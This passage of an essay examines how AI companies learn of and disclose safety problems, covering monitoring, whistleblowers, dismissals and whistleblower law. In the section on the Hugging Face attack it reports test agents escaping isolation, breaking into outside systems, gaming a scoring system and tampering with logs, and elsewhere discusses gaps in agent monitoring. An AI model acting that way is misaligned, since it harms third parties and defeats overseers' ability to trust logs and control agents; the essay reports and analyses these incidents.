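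OpenAI said that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*. This denial does not address the employees' complaint, which Nolan describes as being about executives and silence. OpenAI's public statement did not say when it learned of the agents' activity. The weeks of public silence are well supported, but the claim that executives applied pressure rests on anonymous sources.

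Even if the employees are right, the case provides little evidence about the effects of policing. They described pressure from above to keep something from the public, and the safety team may have known about it all along. The case is closer to Schuett's example of a research lead who threatens an engineer than to a product team that hides a fault from its reviewers.

OpenAI also explained that it had treated the wiki as an example of misalignment, meaning that the agents failed to follow human intentions, and as similar to cases it had already shared. It said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds this partly convincing. The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property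 or the environment. A forgotten website full of messages between agents doesn't clearly fit either category.

The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so regulators may have known before the public did.

If an event fits no reporting category, the person who first noticed it may not pass it on, because no form covers it and no deadline applies. The email test had the same problem. A vague category also gives people who would rather not report an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they were really confused.

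### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

The incident that had kept OpenAI busy took place in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. If they are right, this was again a failure to notice, so engineers had no information to withhold.

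OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own test environment, had been involved between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

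The investigation was mainly about what the agents did, so it doesn't establish which employees knew what, or when. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. According to Nolan, the terms left out a separate break-in at OpenAI's own systems that continued after those dates, and gave the investigators only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had the same difficulty inside their own companies. An outside reviewer that cannot demand records is in effect another advisory team. It may hear more than an enforcer would, but the company decides what to tell it.

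### How far monitoring replaces being told

In most of these cases, the information existed in logs long before anyone read it. Automated monitoring is meant to shorten that delay. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to review tens of millions of records of work by its internal coding agents and flag misbehaviour within 30 minutes, according to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. The monitor identified every incident that employees had reported, and others that would have gone unnoticed.

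A safety team may hardly need employees to come forward with this kind of information, because an engineer leaves the same log whether they like the team or resent it. The reasoning of Baldenius, Meng and Qiu suggests that a team with such a monitor could also be stricter, since it would depend less on what employees tell it.

A perfect match with employees' reports is weaker evidence than it sounds, though. If employees had reported ten incidents, a monitor that catches only 80% of all incidents would still catch all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Employees also tend to notice the most obvious misbehaviour, which is probably the easiest for a monitor to find too. The comparison leaves out any incidents that both missed.

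The summer's events suggest that OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps. Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that two outside researchers found the wiki messages by searching the open web. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back through old runs. An outside review by METR later found gaps in the monitoring's coverage, and OpenAI has since extended it.

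Monitoring also replaces only the first step in passing information from person to person. If a monitor had flagged the Medicare breach within 30 minutes, it would have removed nearly all of the first 54 days of delay, but not the next 29, when the security team knew and the Australian government didn't. In the wiki case, too, somebody would still have had to decide to pass the news on, even with better logs.

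Nor can a monitor pick up an engineer's unwritten suspicions, or read the results of a test that the product lead cancelled.

As part of its plan for AI that can automate research, Anthropic aims for what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with logs of all critical AI development work collected in one place. AI would search these logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by both human and AI insiders.

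This might make people more open, as automatic error detection may have done with American air traffic controllers. But engineers who know that an AI system reads everything they write could start having their most important conversations in person. A company could look for this by checking, after each serious fault, whether anyone had suspected the fault and where they had said so.

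## When concerns leave the company through whistleblowers, resignations and leaks

An engineer whose warning goes unanswered can take it to a regulator or a journalist, or quit. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the usual line of management, whether inside or outside the company. Companies that fear leaks often let fewer people see sensitive work, so a safety team may hear less for reasons unrelated to how strict it is.

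Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern. A company prioritizes its safety or ethics team for a while, but then executives lose interest, commercial goals take over and the team's funding shrinks. Some members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The column's examples include Frances Haugen, who worked at Facebook (now Meta).

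### Facebook after the 2021 disclosures

Haugen was a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, which dealt with election misinformation. Facebook broke up the team soon after the 2020 US election, and Haugen later said this was when she lost trust in the company. In 2021 she gave thousands of pages of internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and to American regulators. She could collect them because Facebook let employees read much of other teams' research.

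In October 2021, The New York Times reported that Facebook was barring most staff from some internal discussion groups about platform safety and elections. A manager told employees that leaks about this work had increased and that outsiders were taking it out of context. Facebook said that leaks made the teams less effective, lowered morale and could put staff at risk.

A company might limit who can read about a fault to reduce the risk of a leak, but this also makes it less likely that someone will recognise the same fault in their own product. Suppose 1,000 people can read a document about a fault, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it within a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 63%. With only 50 readers, it falls to about 5%. But if each reader also has a 1% chance of recognising the fault in their own product, cutting the number of readers from 1,000 to 50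 lowers the chance that anyone does so from almost 100% to about 40%.

A company can improve on this by choosing the 50 readers well, for example by including everyone who builds an assistant that reads email. But it has to know in advance who needs the warning, which open access didn't require.

### What research on internal reporting suggests

A company that wants fewer leaks could encourage employees to report more concerns through its own channels. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through hotlines and similar systems. They compared the number of reports at each company with its later lawsuits and government fines.

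Companies with more internal reports had less legal trouble afterwards. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, the two researchers associated a one standard deviation increase in reporting with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. As with Edmondson's hospital units, an executive who saw a rise in reports as a sign of failure would probably be wrong.

The reports may have let managers fix problems before anyone sued. But well-run companies may also receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits, with neither causing the other. The study didn't measure whether the people who received the reports acted as police or as advisers.

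*Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) examines why employees stay silent, using surveys of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. It compares an inspiring style of leadership with openness, meaning that staff thought their manager listened to ideas and acted on them. Openness was more consistently linked to speaking up, largely because staff with open managers felt safer. The link was strongest among the best-performing employees.

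Managers at the same level of one restaurant chain presumably have similar powers to discipline staff. If so, some of them heard much more than others without giving up any authority. Like Edmondson's study, the result suggests that the product lead's manner may matter more than the safety team's. An engineer good enough to think of testing for hidden instructions may be the sort of person an unreceptive boss silences. As with the hotline study, though, these are associations, and restaurant staff seldom have confidential information that would interest a newspaper.

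### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later revealed the early Bing test in India, left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the demand and released former employees from the promise.

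An exit agreement like this keeps people quiet after they leave, but it can also affect current employees. An employee who expects to need the company's goodwill when they leave has a reason not to make enemies beforehand.

Many people left OpenAI without a public quarrel. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), and that only about 16 remained that August. He described those who left as "individually giving up".

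In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Whistleblower laws were little help, they said, because those laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

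Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter asked companies to commit to four principles, as VentureBeat also reported:

- Make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and don't take away earned pay as punishment for it.
- Provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
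- Support a culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle treats going public as a final step, so a company with working channels would have little to fear from it. But it is hard to decide when a channel has failed. An engineer may think a month without an answer counts as failure, while the safety team thinks it is still investigating.

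### Who the law protects

California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, addresses part of the letter. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB-53 itself. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who reported informed of progress.

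California's law also protects few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition fits a safety team fairly well but probably excludes the engineer who tested the email assistant. The engineer's findings wouldn't qualify either, since a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

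Federal law has no equivalent yet. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, consider Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 the best proposal. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. This standard, which federal law has applied to government employees for decades, is much lower than California's. The bill would cover reports inside the company and to the government, and would bar contracts that force staff to take disputes to private arbitration.

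In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, this time covering contractors too. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains some protections. By early December, attention had moved to three larger bills, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's protections could stay in place.

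Even campaigners don't always treat whistleblower protection as a top priority. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act. But their letter (ARI, 2026) lists whistleblower protection among further measures that deserve attention, not among its minimum demands.

A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and from August 2026 it also covers breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report inside the company or to an authority. They can also go public if the authority doesn't act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. If the company then dismisses them, it has to prove that it did so for another reason.

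The directive already covered data protection, so an engineer in Europe who reported that the email assistant was about to leak private files might well be protected. Here a general privacy rule could protect the engineer better than a law about AI catastrophes. But the directive still covers only reports about breaches of law, and a new kind of dangerous model behaviour may not break any law.

The reporting policies of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly cover the companies' own channels, so they are less useful to someone deciding how much to tell an outside safety researcher.

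These protections could also affect what product teams tell a safety team. A product lead may confide in a safety adviser who has no power inside the company. If the adviser can safely go to the attorney general, they have some power, and a nervous product lead might say less. Supporters of a strong safety team could reply that the same threat makes executives take the adviser seriously. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in an AI company. Under California's law, these effects would mostly involve safety staff, because they are the people it protects.

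### David Robinson's resignation

An employee can also resign and publish an opinion without disclosing secrets. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care.

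Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wants something closer to the precautions at a nuclear plant, with backup systems that catch human mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He thinks new rules alone would not be enough. In an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he repeated that the "culture is broken".

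OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This doesn't answer Robinson's main point, since he accepts that OpenAI improves its safeguards after each failure but thinks this is the wrong way to work.

Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of what safety staff learned before a launch. He complained about haste and culture but didn't accuse product teams of hiding results. That fits the interviews in which ethics staff blamed deadlines more than fear. But this is one former employee's judgement, and he might not have known what people left out of the reports.

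A resignation can have more effect outside a company than a warning had inside it. In September 2026, people familiar with a bipartisan Senate bill said that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had largely prompted the bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Safety staff who can't stop a launch may notice that they get more attention by leaving.

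### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports said OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

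OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

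The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe three rather different cases.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says the company told him, only in person, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was working out its rules as it went.

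Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' written reasoning open to monitoring, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

Wang's case was about access to an email inbox, which an executive had given her for recruiting. She says she later asked the IT department to remove her access and it failed to do so. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

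All three deny giving The Information, a technology news site, the material for a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. They point out that the article harmed their work.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company punished conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier. Both could be partly right if a written policy was strict but managers had let people ignore it. The policy that applied at the time and the investigation's findings might settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't published them. It may have good reasons, such as employees' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit.

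Korbak and colleagues also say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They can't easily measure this from outside the company, and they want the public to take their side. But staff could be afraid even if OpenAI hasn't retaliated against anyone. If they can't tell what the three did wrong, cautious employees will keep quiet about much that they are allowed to say.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI staff used to speak freely. According to the letter, 394 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public petition about pacing AI development, before the dismissals. Comparing that number with how many sign a similar petition next year would be a rough test of whether staff still speak freely, although the petition's cause and wording would also affect the result.

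In this dispute, the safety staff were the ones being policed. The three researchers worry about what they and their colleagues can tell each other and outsiders, which is a separate issue from what product teams tell them. But a stricter rule on sensitive information could affect both, because a product team could cite it when refusing to share a test result. The safety team couldn't easily tell whether the rule was the real reason or an excuse.

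The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. It also asks the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because a company that wants to punish real leaks needs its staff to believe that it punishes only those.

In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses his account. Aschenbrenner said the company's stated reason was that he had shared a safety document with outside researchers, which he considered normal practice. He had also complained to the board about security. OpenAI denied that his complaints led to his dismissal.

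Sayidali and colleagues describe another case, from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections weren't the reason and gave another, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues observe, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation. The company can't easily prove that it isn't, either, so employees have to judge by what they already think of their managers.

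### When a warning becomes evidence

Companies also restrict information because of lawsuits. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents. Suppose the email assistant leaks a user's files and the user sues. If the engineer had written to the safety team two weeks before launch to report 6 leaks in 200 attempts, that message would help prove that the company knew of the danger. A company that knew and launched anyway can owe much more than one that made an honest mistake.

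Taking away a safety team's veto would not make staff less afraid of lawsuits, because a court can demand informal messages to an adviser as easily as a formal report to an enforcer. An advisory team may even increase the legal risk, since people write less carefully to colleagues they trust.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling on the American government's case against Google's search monopoly, wrote that he was "taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had let many staff chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours, and employees had copied lawyers into messages to make them look confidential. The case was about competition, but an engineer who learns to write this way will probably do so on every subject, including safety.

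Copying in a lawyer protects less than many people think. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a court could still ask an engineer under oath how often an AI assistant leaked files. Privilege can also make information harder to share, because a company may lose the protection if it gives a privileged report to outsiders. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the report from an evaluator such as METR.

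### Lawyers and research at Meta

In September 2025 The Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that after Haugen's disclosures the company's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block such research.

According to the documents, Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects about six weeks after Haugen's documents became public. Researchers could reduce the legal risk by involving lawyers, so that privilege might protect the work. They could also describe findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

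One of the employees, Jason Sattizahn, described an interview with a family in Germany. A teenage boy told the researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, through Meta's headset. Sattizahn said his boss then ordered the recording and written notes of the boy's claim deleted.

Meta said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false story, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety. It also said that privacy law requires a company to delete information about children under 13 if it has no parent's consent to keep it.

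The number of studies shows that research continued, but not whether lawyers changed what researchers could ask or write down, which was the main allegation. However, the employees chose which documents to hand over, and those may not be typical. The privacy argument could explain deleting a recording, but it is a weaker reason for keeping no note of the danger, because a note without names could have warned the product team.

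If the employees are right, the first leak led to rules that made researchers write less, and the next leak was about those rules. A company that treats each disclosure mainly as a security failure could repeat this several times.

A safety team can look for signs of whether engineers fear lawsuits or a blocked launch. Engineers who worry about lawsuits will often explain a problem by phone but refuse to put it in an email, while those who worry about a blocked launch have reason to avoid the phone too. If a team hears plenty in person but receives empty forms, the engineers may therefore be afraid of lawsuits.

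A 2005 federal law partly protects American hospitals that report errors to special patient safety organisations. Courts generally can't use those reports in malpractice cases, but the patient's medical record remains available as evidence. Similar protection for an AI company might cover an engineer's speculation about why an assistant obeys hidden instructions, while leaving the test log available to a court. A user whose files had leaked could still prove what the tests found, but would have a harder time showing how the company had interpreted the results.
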